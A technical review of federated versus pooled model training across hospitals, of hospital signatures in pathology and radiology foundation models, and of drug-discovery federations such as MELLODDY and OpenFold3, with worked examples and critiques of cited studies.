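Federated training usually beats local training at the hospitals that take part, and it often performs nearly as well as pooling, though in some studies it has done much worse than pooling. Far fewer studies have compared federated and pooled models at hospitals that did not take part. Two studies from 2026 found that federated models did better than pooled ones at these outside hospitals, but neither shows that keeping the records separate was the reason.

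### How federated averaging works

Most federations use federated averaging or a variant of it. Rubak, Haghighat and colleagues (2026) describe the standard version in *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular*. In each round, every hospital trains its copy of the shared model, usually for one or more passes through its records. A server then averages the parameters of these copies, weighting each copy by its hospital's number of training cases. The rounds continue until the model stops improving.

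Suppose hospital A has 3,000 patients and hospital B has 1,000, and one of the model's parameters is 1.0 at the start of a round. Training at A raises it to 1.4, and training at B lowers it to 0.6. The server gives A's value a weight of three quarters and B's a weight of one quarter, so the new value is 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.2. With equal weights, the new value would be 1.0, unchanged from the start of the round.

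If each hospital took a single training step per round, using all its records, this procedure would be equivalent to pooled training. A basic training step changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the error. The slope for the pooled records is the average of the hospitals' slopes, weighted by their numbers of cases, so averaging the hospitals' steps with the same weights gives exactly the pooled step.

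In practice hospitals take many training steps between rounds, because every round takes time and network capacity. Each copy then moves towards the best model for its own hospital, and the average of those models need not be the best model for all the hospitals together. Suppose A and B have equal numbers of patients and the model has one parameter, w. The error at A is (w − 2)², which is lowest at w = 2, and the error at B is 4w², which is lowest at w = 0. The average error is lowest at w = 0.4, where it is 1.6. But averaging the parameters ignores how much faster the error rises at B, so if each hospital trains to its own optimum in every round, the server always receives 2 and 0 and returns 1, where the average error is 2.5.

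This problem would disappear if the two hospitals had the same optimum, and it gets worse as hospitals differ more and as they train for longer between rounds. FedProx, a common variant, adds a penalty for moving far from the shared model, which limits how far the copies drift apart.

### Federations of real hospitals

The best-known large federation covers 71 sites. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, used it to train a model that outlines glioblastoma, a malignant brain tumour. The University of Pennsylvania led the project, according to *OpenFL*, a paper on the software behind it. The team started from a publicly available model and updated it at the sites. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* reports a resulting gain in Dice score of about 25% across the sites.

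That gain is relative to the starting model, which was trained on far less data. It shows that a federation can train on siloed records that would otherwise have been unavailable, and for a rare disease this may matter more than anything else. It doesn't show whether a pooled model trained on the same records would have done better or worse.

*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge. In one part of the challenge, which used simulated federations, methods that adapted each site's weight during training did better. In the other, the organisers tested leading tumour-outlining models on data held at 32 institutions around the world. The models generalised well on average, but the worst cases revealed failures specific to particular data. This second part tested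 segmentation models in general, so it is not evidence for or against federated training.

A German federation addresses robustness more directly, because it tested models at hospitals left out of training. In *Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology*, Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024) trained models at six university hospitals to outline three kinds of abnormality on lung CT scans. Radiologists drew the outlines by hand at three of the hospitals and corrected outlines drawn by software at the other three.

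The left-out-site test used only the three hospitals with hand-drawn outlines, so each federated model was trained on data from two hospitals. The average Dice score at the third was 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.46). Across four measures of accuracy, the federated model ranked above the other hospitals' individual models and above an ensemble that combined their predictions. There was no pooled model, since the records never left the hospitals.

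Bujotzek and colleagues also combined the federated model with the test hospital's own model, which raised the Dice score to 0.46. When the test hospital joined the federation first, the same combination scored 0.47. A hospital that used the federated model without joining therefore did almost as well as one that joined. With three hospitals and such wide margins of error, a real benefit from joining could easily have gone undetected.

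Enlarging the federation from three hospitals to six didn't clearly help. Neither the hospitals with hand-drawn outlines nor those with corrected ones improved on all four measures, which Bujotzek and colleagues attribute to differences between the two ways of drawing. The central team couldn't look at the scans, so it found some labelling inconsistencies only when the model did badly at particular hospitals. A team with pooled records could have checked the outlines before training.

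### Federated and pooled models at participating sites

A direct comparison needs records that researchers can also pool, so nearly all such studies simulate the federation on one computer. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) report the closest match between the two methods in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*. They used 54,446 blood samples from 25 donation centres in England to predict iron deficiency from a routine blood count. Mean AUC was 0.872 with both federated training and pooling, and 0.845 with local models. Federated training helped 24 of the 25 centres, and the exception already had the best local model (AUC 0.898).

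Their method goes beyond plain averaging by giving each centre its own model. What the centres learn together serves as a prior, an initial estimate of the parameters that each centre then adjusts to its own donors. The pooled model was the same for every centre, so the tie is between a federated method with local adaptation and a pooled one without it. Letting each centre fine-tune the pooled model too would have made the comparison fairer.

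Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, using data on 22,234 people starting HIV treatment at six sites in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras and Mexico. They repeated each experiment on 250 random splits of the data. The table shows the mean AUC for four outcomes.

| Outcome | Local | Federated averaging | Federated, fine-tuned | Pooled | Pooled, fine-tuned |
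|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 1 year | 0.747 | 0.757 | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Death within 3 years | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.747 |
| AIDS-defining cancer within 1 year | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Tuberculosis within 1 year | 0.765 | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.779 | 0.777 |

Plain federated averaging achieved about two thirds of pooling's gain over local models for death within one year and for tuberculosis, nearly all of it for cancer, and none of it for death within three years. The differences are small in every row. The local figures may also be slightly too low because, as in the heart surgery study by Cao and colleagues, they come from ranking patients from all the sites together even though different models scored them.

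Haiti, with 13,456 of the patients, gained almost nothing from any kind of sharing, while the small sites in Mexico and Honduras gained much more. To separate the effect of size from other differences between sites, Jackson and colleagues shuffled all the patients at random into six groups of the same sizes as the real sites. Smaller groups again generally gained more, but the gains didn't match those at the real sites. The two Honduran sites, for example, had similar numbers of patients but benefited by very different amounts.

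Another of their experiments shows the effect of drift. They divided the Brazilian patients into artificial sites and made the sites increasingly different. Pooling performed best throughout. Federated averaging got worse for all four outcomes as the sites diverged, and local models could outperform it when the sites differed most.

*Med-MMFL* (Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) compared pooling with six federated methods on five datasets, each combining several kinds of medical data. The table gives the pooled score and the best federated score for each dataset, out of 100.

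| Task | Measure | Pooled | Best federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours on MRI | Dice | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| Identifying findings from chest X-rays and reports | AUC | 92.4 | 84.8 |
| Matching X-rays to heart recordings and blood tests | Accuracy | 41.4 | 38.1 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions about pathology images | F1 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Answering questions about records and X-rays | F1 | 52.4 | 51.6 |

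Chhetri and colleagues describe the difference as minimal, typically below 1 to 1.5%, on most datasets except chest X-rays, where they put it at "nearly 7%" (the scores in the table differ by 7.6 points). But the right-hand column makes federated training look better than it is, because it shows the best of 18 to 42 results per dataset. Only the brain tumour data had a version divided by real hospital. There, plain averaging scored 81.8 and the best of the six methods scored 82.4, which are 3.1 and 2.5 points below pooling.

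Domain shift can't explain the large chest X-ray gap, because all the images came from the Boston hospital in the opening example. Chhetri and colleagues divided them among three or five imaginary hospitals. With three hospitals, plain averaging scored 83.0 when the hospitals had the same mix of diagnoses and 84.1 when their mixes were very different. With five, the scores were 80.2 and 82.7. Accuracy therefore fell when the data were split among more hospitals, but not when the hospitals' diagnoses differed more. Splitting the training seems to have caused the loss, perhaps because the training schedule or settings suited the pooled model better.

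Rubak and colleagues also found a sizeable gap when predicting from dental X-rays whether a wisdom tooth overlaps the canal that carries a nerve through the jaw. AUC was 0.831 with pooling, 0.757 with federated averaging and 0.672 on average for local models. Each of their eight "sites" was a batch of images labelled by a different dentist. One dentist recorded an overlap in 12% of images, while three others who labelled images from the same collection recorded it in 36% to 41%. These differences in labelling may have made the sites' copies of the model diverge. Burkhart and colleagues found a gap of only 0.01 to 0.02 between federated training and pooling in hospital records.

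Plain federated averaging can fail completely. *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* (Bhalla, Dueñas Gaviria and colleagues, 2026) used CT scans from three German hospitals to predict whether pancreatic cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Federated averaging had a balanced accuracy of 0.461, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the model predicted spread for nearly everyone. A version that gives less weight to hospitals with an unusual mix of labels or an unusual local model reached 0.587, close to the 0.601 from pooling. Even the pooled model was not much better than guessing, and all three figures are imprecise because only about 34 test patients had no spread.

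Zhang and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues used real sites and simulated only the exchange of models, so their results should be a good guide to accuracy in a real federation, though less so to the practical difficulties. Simulations that divide one hospital's data into imaginary hospitals are less trustworthy because they leave out the real differences between hospitals. Real deployments remain rare. Zhang and colleagues cite a review that found them in only about 5% of federated studies in healthcare. They installed their own system at five institutions in four countries, but training there was still awaiting approvals.

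Hospitals may also add random noise to their updates so that the updates don't reveal information about patients, and enough noise makes the model less accurate. Some of the noise cancels when the server averages the updates. If k hospitals count equally and add independent noise of the same size, the noise in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Averaging removes 80% of it with 25 hospitals but only 42% with three, so a small federation would lose more accuracy for the same protection. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such noise, so their finding that federated training matched pooling might not hold when it is added.

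### Federated and pooled models at new sites

*MORPHFED* (Ansah, Ruffell and colleagues, 2026) trained models to identify types of white blood cell in microscope images from two institutions, then tested them on 12,992 images from a hospital in Barcelona. Balanced accuracy on the Barcelona images was 67% for two federated methods and 64% for pooling. On new images from the two training institutions, pooling did better, with 66.5% against 58.0% for the better federated method.

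This is the pattern to expect if pooling fits the training sites more closely and federated training learns something more general. But the advantage in Barcelona depends on the scoring method. FedMedian, one of the two federated methods, beat pooling on four of the nine cell types, did worse on four and tied on one. Its mean F1 score across the nine types was 0.62, the same as for pooling. FedOpt, the other federated method, averaged 0.64.

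The difference may also be partly due to chance. FedMedian sets each parameter to the median of the hospitals' values, which for two hospitals is the midpoint. The two institutions had 9,283 and 8,985 images of the shared cell types, so ordinary federated averaging should have combined their values in almost the same way. Yet on images from the training institutions, the two methods scored 58.0% and 55.9%. Since two nearly identical methods differed by 2 points, a 3-point difference at a single new hospital is weak evidence.

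Trottet, Doenz and colleagues (2026) studied many more sites in *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*. They used records of sick children from health facilities in Tanzania and Rwanda to predict eight diagnoses, including malaria, anaemia and pneumonia. They trained models at 30 facilities, each with at most 500 patients, and tested them at 18 others. Both federated models did better than the pooled model at the new facilities, but at the participating facilities the better of the two only matched it.

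That better model has a small network for each clinical variable, which updates a running summary of the patient, and one for each diagnosis, which takes that summary as input. A facility trains and shares only the networks for the variables it records, so the group doesn't have to discard variables that some members lack. On the 18 new facilities, the model scored 0.80 for the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model finds true cases without raising false alarms. The conventional federated model scored 0.77. With 70% of the test patients' remaining information deleted at random, the better model's lead over the conventional one at participating facilities grew from 4% to 22%.

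The modular design can't explain the advantage over pooling, because the pooled model had the same design. But the facilities were more alike than most hospitals are. All used the same decision-support software, which guided the consultation and produced the diagnoses used as labels, so labelling rules hardly varied. The significance tests compare five training runs on the same test data, so they don't show how much the result would change with 18 different facilities.

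### Is averaging a form of regularisation?

Regularisation is anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Trottet and colleagues suggest that federated averaging acts as regularisation because it makes the updates noisier and gives every facility the same weight, which keeps the model from fitting mainly to the largest ones. Chhetri and colleagues suggest something similar for the cases where a federated model beat pooling: updates from differing hospitals move the model towards parameter values where small changes hardly affect the error, and such models tend to generalise better.

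None of these studies tested the explanation, and some of their results fit it badly. In Chhetri and colleagues' benchmark, federated training beat pooling on only one dataset, the pathology questions, and in only 6 of the 18 results for that dataset. The highest of those six came from a split in which all the simulated hospitals had the same mix of data, so differences between hospitals can't have produced that gain. The HIV simulations also fit the explanation badly, since federated averaging got worse as the sites became less alike.

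Equal weighting more plausibly explains the result in Tanzania and Rwanda, and a pooled model can use it too. In the earlier artefact example, 90% of the training cases came from a hospital where the artefact had a strength of 1 and 10% from one where it was −1. The table extends the example to a federated model that averages the two hospitals' fully trained linear models once, and shows accuracy at a new hospital where the strength is −1.

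| Training method | Hospitals weighted by number of cases | Hospitals weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 64% | 84% |
| Federated | 56% | 84% |

With the same weighting, the federated model is never better than the pooled one. But a researcher who compared an equally weighted federated model (84%) with an ordinary pooled model (64%) might attribute the difference to federation rather than to the weighting. Trottet and colleagues made this kind of comparison. Their modular federated model and their test score both counted every facility equally, while their pooled model learned most from the facilities with the most patients.

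Equal weighting can't explain much of the Barcelona result, because the two institutions had almost the same number of images of the shared cell types. The noisier updates might explain more of it, as might a difference in how the researchers handled rare cell types. Ansah and colleagues describe giving rare types extra weight in their federated set-up, but it isn't clear whether they did the same for the pooled model.

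The evidence at new sites is also limited for a claim this general, since it comes from one hospital in one study and 18 facilities with shared software in another. Cao and colleagues' federated method, which combined the hospitals' predictions instead of averaging model parameters, did slightly worse than pooling at four new hospitals.

A fair test would train four models on the same records for the same amount of time:

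- a pooled model that counts every case equally
- a pooled model that counts every hospital equally
- a federated model trained at the real hospitals
- a federated model trained at imaginary hospitals, made by shuffling all the patients at random

Researchers would repeat the training several times and test every model at dozens of new hospitals. If the second model did as well as the third, weighting would explain the advantage and the regularisation claim would fail. If the fourth did as well as the third, the benefit would come from averaging in general, and a group with pooled records could get it by splitting those records at random. The results would support the claim that differences between hospitals make federated models more robust only if the third model beat all the others at most of the new hospitals.

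## Does large-scale pretraining remove the need for data from many institutions?

Current evidence does not show that large-scale pretraining removes the need for data from many institutions. Pretraining here means training a network on a large collection of images without diagnoses. It often makes the models built on that network more accurate, even on data from other hospitals, and it reduces the number of labelled cases a hospital needs. But the features of pretrained pathology models still reveal which hospital an image came from, often more clearly than they reveal the disease. It is unclear whether images from one large hospital could replace images from many, because none of the main studies varies only the number of institutions.

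### What a network learns without labels

In one common method, masked image modelling, researchers hide part of each image and train a network to fill it in. In another, contrastive learning, they make two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring it. They then train the network to compute similar features (lists of numbers that describe an image) for the two copies and different features for other images. Burkhart and colleagues trained their generative records model in a similar way, by having it predict the next event in a hospital stay. A network pretrained on a large scale and reused for many tasks is usually called a foundation model.

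*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) describes how pathology models use such a network. Researchers cut each slide into small patches and use the network to compute each patch's features. They then train a much smaller model on those features to predict an outcome such as the tumour's grade, and only this last step needs labels.

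Pretraining on unlabelled images could make models more robust. These images are easier to collect than labelled ones, so they can come from more hospitals and scanners. A network trained without labels also can't learn the hospitals' different labelling habits.

However, information about the scanner and the stain helps with the pretraining task. The visible and hidden parts of a patch share a stain, so a network that recognises the stain can fill in the hidden part more accurately. Two altered copies of an image come from the same scanner, so traces of the scanner help to match them unless the alterations hide those traces. The features may then carry the hospital's signature into every model built on them, and those models can use it as a shortcut, as ordinary pathology models do.

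### Hospital signatures in pretrained pathology models

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly the features of ten models encode the medical centre. They used 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, covering five cancer types and five centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features. Their robustness index is the total number of these neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the total number from the same centre. If 30 of the 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75.

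Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1 (1.2). Phikon-v2 had one of the lowest scores (0.74), below its predecessor, Phikon (0.84). An index of 1 is not a high standard, because features with no information would also score about 1. With the mix of patches in this dataset, randomly chosen neighbours would share the cancer type 21% of the time and the centre also 21% of the time.

A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's features identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time. Across models, features that were better for identifying the cancer type also tended to be better for identifying the centre. De Jong and colleagues therefore question whether the models' accuracy would hold at new centres.

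Features that reveal the centre don't cause errors if the final classifier ignores that information, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the misclassified patches. Their classifier gave each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. For breast and colon cancer, which all five centres supplied, they looked at the neighbours responsible for each error. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With Phikon-v2's features, over 95% of the closest ones did. Differences in prevalence can't explain this, because each centre supplied equal numbers of breast and colon patches.

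*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models and 34 centres in a benchmark called PathoROB, and found robustness problems in every model. Scores on PathoROB's version of the index, where 1 means full robustness, ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Standardising the stain and statistically correcting the features reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. One reason may be that centres also differ in surgical technique and laboratory protocol, as *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) notes, and colour correction can't undo those differences.

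The rankings do not seem to depend much on the dataset or measure. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested 20 models with a newer measure and found similar rankings on three benchmarks. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) found that another measure of centre information, based on how tightly each centre's images cluster, agreed with the robustness index.

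Further training can weaken the signature. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that every model's average PathoROB index rose, by 0.048 to 0.366, and that the scores converged near 0.9. The features separated the biological classes almost as well as before. Robustness therefore depends on the training method as well as the choice of images.

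### Do pathology models become more robust with more images?

Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, tested whether tissue class or institution has more influence on a model's similarity ratings. The model compares a reference patch with two others, one of the same tissue class from a different institution and one of a different class from the same institution. The answer is correct if the model rates the first as more similar. Guessing would score 50%, so a lower score means that the institution tends to outweigh the tissue class.

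The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five pathology models and, for comparison, models with more general training. DINOv2 was trained on everyday photographs. Qwen3.5 is a general-purpose language model that also accepts images, which its image encoder turns into features.

| Model | Lymph nodes, 2 institutions | Lung, 3 institutions | Breast, 4 institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2H | 61 | 31 | 56 |
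| H-optimus-0 | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| Midnight | 64 | 36 | 48 |
| CONCH v1.5 | 57 | 37 | 47 |
| Virchow2 | 63 | 44 | 57 |
| DINOv2 | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5, image encoder alone | 56 | 41 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5, full model | 68 | 59 | 57 |

All five pathology models did worse than guessing across institutions on the lung slides. They scored 63% to 69% when all three patches came from the same institution, so they could distinguish the tissue to some extent. None did better than DINOv2 across institutions.

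The full Qwen3.5 model did much better than its image encoder alone. The features therefore probably contain information about the tissue that a simple measure of distance between them obscures. (The language models also had an advantage, because their instructions told them to ignore staining. But one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, still beat the best pathology model on the lymph nodes without that instruction, by 66.8% to 64.0%.)

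A classifier trained on labelled cases could also learn to give the tissue more weight, and cases from several hospitals would still help it learn which features to ignore.

Zhang and colleagues found that pathology models trained on more than 100 million patches did no better across slides and institutions than models trained on far fewer. Midnight, whose developers describe it as needing orders of magnitude less data, had the best lymph-node score of the five models. Zhang and colleagues suspect the training objective is the problem, rather than a lack of images. The evidence for this is weak because the five models also differ in design, size and data sources.

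In PathoROB, by contrast, robustness had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data across 20 models, as *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports. Twenty models are better evidence than five, but the correlation has the same weakness, because a model trained on more images may also be newer, larger or trained on images from more hospitals. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites studies in which features encoded the centre and scanner more prominently than the biology, regardless of the amount of data or model size. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they look, since more data could weaken the hospital's signature and still leave it stronger than the signs of disease.

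Model size seems to matter less beyond a certain point. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve pathology models and found that mid-sized models were about as robust as larger ones.

*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* offers some evidence that the variety of the images matters more than their number, though it also relies on comparing existing models. Virchow and Virchow2 allow a closer comparison because both have 632 million parameters. According to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*, Virchow's 1.5 million slides came from one cancer centre in New York, while Virchow2's 3.1 million came from that centre and others around the world. In de Jong and colleagues' test, the index was 0.93 for Virchow and 1.2 for Virchow2. But Virchow2's developers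 also used about twice as many slides and trained it at several magnifications, so the extra institutions may not explain the higher index.

### More X-rays from one hospital system

In radiology, *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (Ilse, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) came closest to varying only the number of images. The researchers continued pretraining two existing chest X-ray models, MedImageInsight and RAD-DINO, on 30,000 to 3.5 million images from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. MedImageInsight learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and RAD-DINO from X-rays alone. The models stayed the same size and all the added images came from one institution, but training time increased with the number of images.

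The researchers then froze each network and trained a classifier on its features, using labelled images from the dataset they were testing it on. The table gives the average area under the precision–recall curve, multiplied by 100, on Mayo's patients and on VinDR, a public collection from elsewhere.

| Model | Mayo, before | Mayo, after 3.5 million images | VinDR, before | VinDR, after 3.5 million images |
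|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight | 50.3 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 58.9 |
| RAD-DINO | 49.6 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 57.7 |

Scores on Mayo's patients rose steadily but slowly with more images. Ilse and colleagues estimated from fitted curves that ten times as many images would raise MedImageInsight's score by about 3% and RAD-DINO's by about 1%. For some tasks, pretraining on 30,000 local images was enough to beat the original models, so a hospital may gain from pretraining on its own archive even if it shares no data.

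The results on VinDR were less clear. MedImageInsight improved, but only with more than 100,000 Mayo images, and RAD-DINO got worse as more were added. VinDR has only about 9,000 images, a tenth of them for testing, so Ilse and colleagues are cautious about the trend. They suggest that RAD-DINO's original training data resembled VinDR more closely than the Mayo images did, and that the network lost some of what it had learned from that original data.

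Those original images came from several institutions. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) lists RAD-DINO's sources as including the Boston, Stanford, NIH and Spanish collections common in chest X-ray research. So the network had better features for VinDR after training on about 840,000 images from several institutions than it had after training on 3.5 million more from one. This fits the view that variety matters more than volume, but it is a single result on a small dataset.

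Outlining tubes and catheters gave the opposite result. On another outside collection, RAD-DINO did this much better after training on the Mayo images. For breathing tubes, the greatest distance between the predicted and true outlines fell from 21.4 to 13.1. A tube looks much the same everywhere, and Mayo has many examples, so more images from one institution may be enough for this task. The Mayo images also came from scanners by 19 manufacturers, so they are more varied than one might expect from a single institution.

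### Tests at hospitals outside the training data

*Enabling Ultra-Fast Cardiovascular Imaging Across Heterogeneous Clinical Environments* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes CardioMM, a model that doesn't make diagnoses but reconstructs full heart MRI images from faster scans that collect only part of the usual data. The researchers trained it on data from eight centres and, without retraining it, tested it on 321 people at four others, where it beat every competing method.

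At a British centre, CardioMM scored 32.28 decibels for similarity to the full scan, 0.57 more than the best competitor, or about 12% less squared error. A smaller neural network did up to 9% worse than the conventional method used in commercial scanners. All the neural networks were trained on the same data from several centres, so that was not enough by itself to make a model transfer well. It also means the comparison does not show how CardioMM would have done with data from one centre. CardioMM's design may help too, because it repeatedly checks the reconstruction against the measurements from the patient's own scan, and a diagnostic model has no equivalent check.

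In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained two models on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. They fine-tuned each model to outline organs or lesions in one dataset, then tested it on another with different scanners and patients. Across seven such pairs, the better model averaged a Dice score of 84.4 (out of 100) on the original datasets and 74.9 on the new ones. The same kind of network without pretraining scored 70.4 on the new datasets.

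Pretraining added 4.5 points on outside data, but most of that was a general improvement that hardly narrowed the gap between old and new datasets. The pretrained model lost about 9.5 points on the new datasets, keeping 88.8% of its original score, while the other network lost about 10 points and kept 87.4%.

Harsy and colleagues also sent the models to academic and industrial partners, who fine-tuned and tested them on their own data without sharing it. Pretrained models did better overall than models trained from scratch, and the gain was largest where partners had few labelled cases. In a separate test with ten labelled cases, pretraining raised the Dice score by an average of 3 points. These results support pretraining as a starting point for a local model, but because every partner trained the models further, they don't show that a hospital could use one without local labels.

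### Separating images, institutions and model size

The table sets out what differed between the models in each comparison.

| Comparison | Number of images | Number of institutions | Model size | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse and colleagues, Mayo X-rays | Varied | One for all added images | Fixed | Training time |
| Virchow and Virchow2 | Varied | Varied | Fixed | Training method |
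| PathoROB's 20 models | Varied | Varied | Varied | Design and training method |
| CardioMM and its neural competitors | Fixed | Fixed | Varied | Design |
| nnFoundation, with and without pretraining | Varied | Varied | Fixed | Types of scan in the pretraining data |

Only the Mayo study comes close to isolating one of the three factors, the number of images. Harsy and colleagues say they can't tell whether their gains came from the number or diversity of the scans, the mixture of scan types, or how they selected the data. To find out, they would have had to pretrain the models again on different collections, which was too expensive.

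To isolate the effect of the number of institutions, researchers could pretrain one copy of a network on a million images from one hospital and another on a million in total from fifty, train the final classifiers on the same labelled cases, and test both at other hospitals. If the fifty-hospital network did no better, a hospital with a large archive would have little reason to seek partners for pretraining, though it might still need their labelled cases.

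Studies often omit even the simpler test at an outside hospital. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 studies and found that 56 used data from several centres. Only 23 explicitly tested whether the model worked across centres, and four tested it across scanners.

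## Does the benefit appear outside medicine?

Multi-site training has also helped institutions outside medicine, but tests at non-participating institutions are even rarer there than in radiology. In drug discovery, the largest federation produced small gains for its members, and a newer federation for predicting molecular structures produced much larger gains. Some robotics laboratories did better with a shared model than with their own. The evidence is weakest in finance, because the best-known experiments use artificial data or institutions.

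### New molecules instead of new patients

Drug companies train models to predict how a molecule will behave before anyone makes it. They train these models on their own libraries of molecules and the molecules' results in laboratory tests. According to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), companies treat these data as trade secrets because patents don't yet protect most of them.

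A drug company's model faces domain shift even within the company, whenever chemists start work on a new family of molecules. Chemists call the region of chemistry where they can trust a model's predictions its applicability domain. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* argues that training on molecules from several companies should widen this region. Private data are usually cleaner than public data, as *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* notes, but they may cover only the chemistry that interested one company.

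A simple way to draw the boundary is to compare a new molecule with its nearest neighbour in the training data. Tanimoto similarity, a common measure, is the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number found in either. Suppose a new molecule has 40 features and company A's closest molecule has 50, with 30 in common. The similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. If company B has a molecule with 44 features and shares 36 of them with the new molecule, the similarity is 36/48 = 0.75. With a cutoff of 0.6, the new molecule is outside the domain of A's model but inside that of a joint model.

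### MELLODDY

The first large test was MELLODDY, a federation of ten drug companies that ran from 2019 to 2022. It used more than 2.6 billion activity measurements on over 21 million compounds in 40,000 assays, according to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. The companies jointly trained the main layers of a neural network, but each kept the output layers for its own assays private. The model could therefore fit two companies' assays even if their results conflicted, much as Cohen and colleagues' X-ray network had a separate output for each collection. However, a company outside the group can't use the shared layers until it has trained its own outputs.

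All ten companies' models improved modestly. The review reports the gains as a "relative improvement of proximity to perfection", which is the share of the gap to a perfect score that a model closed. The gain was 4% for models that classify molecules as active or inactive and 2% for models that predict a quantity. The companies' own classification models had areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.6 to 0.8. A model that scored 0.70 had 0.30 left to gain, so a 4% improvement would raise its score to 0.712.

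The applicability domain grew more noticeably. MELLODDY measured it by conformal efficiency, the share of molecules that get exactly one label from conformal prediction. The median increase was 12%. Conformal prediction gives each molecule every label that is plausible at a chosen error rate. Suppose that, among molecules with known results, 90% of the active ones score above 0.4 and 90% of the inactive ones score below 0.6. A new molecule that scores 0.7 gets the single label "active", while one that scores 0.5 gets both labels, so the chemist learns nothing from the prediction. If the 12% is a relative gain, a company whose model gave a single label to half its molecules would now get one for 56%.

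A definite answer can still be wrong, and the error rate holds only if the new molecules resemble those used to set the two cutoffs. The larger domain therefore doesn't show that the model works on chemistry that none of the ten companies has studied.

Secrecy also makes a fair test harder to design. If a company's test molecule has a near-copy in a partner's training data, the joint model may score well on it without having learned anything general. The usual precaution is to keep similar molecules on the same side of the train-test split, but *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* points out that partners can't compare their structures, because similarity itself is sensitive information. Instead, every company can apply the same fixed rule, such as assigning each molecule by its core ring structure. Molecules with the same core are then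 on the same side at every company, without any company seeing another's list.

The companies with the most data seem to have gained least. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) quotes Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist: "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." Hospital records show the same pattern, which the averaging example also predicts. A federation may therefore struggle to keep the members whose data the others need most.

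### Five companies and OpenFold3

A federation that reported its results in 2026 achieved a much larger gain on a different problem. OpenFold3, from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University, is a co-folding model, which predicts the joint three-dimensional shape of a protein and a small molecule bound to it (a ligand). Such models learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Only about 10,600 of its more than 240,000 structures contain an approved or experimental drug, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* by Apheris, the company that supplies the federation's software.

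Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda fine-tuned OpenFold3 on 20,167 private structures and tested it on 1,056 others. This was an internal test, because the test structures came from the same five companies. Each company chose test projects that were unlikely to appear in the others' training data, according to *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a Chinese-language article on NetEase (网易). The table also includes Boltz-2, the strongest public model in the comparison.

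| Model | Correct ligand poses | High-quality interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before fine-tuning | 28.9% | 35.6% |
| Boltz-2 | 36.5% | 40.9% |
| OpenFold3 after federated fine-tuning | 46.8% | 52.1% |

A pose is correct if the predicted ligand lies within 2 ångströms of its true position, slightly more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The interface, the region where protein and ligand touch, counts as high-quality if the distances between nearby atoms closely match those measured by experiment.

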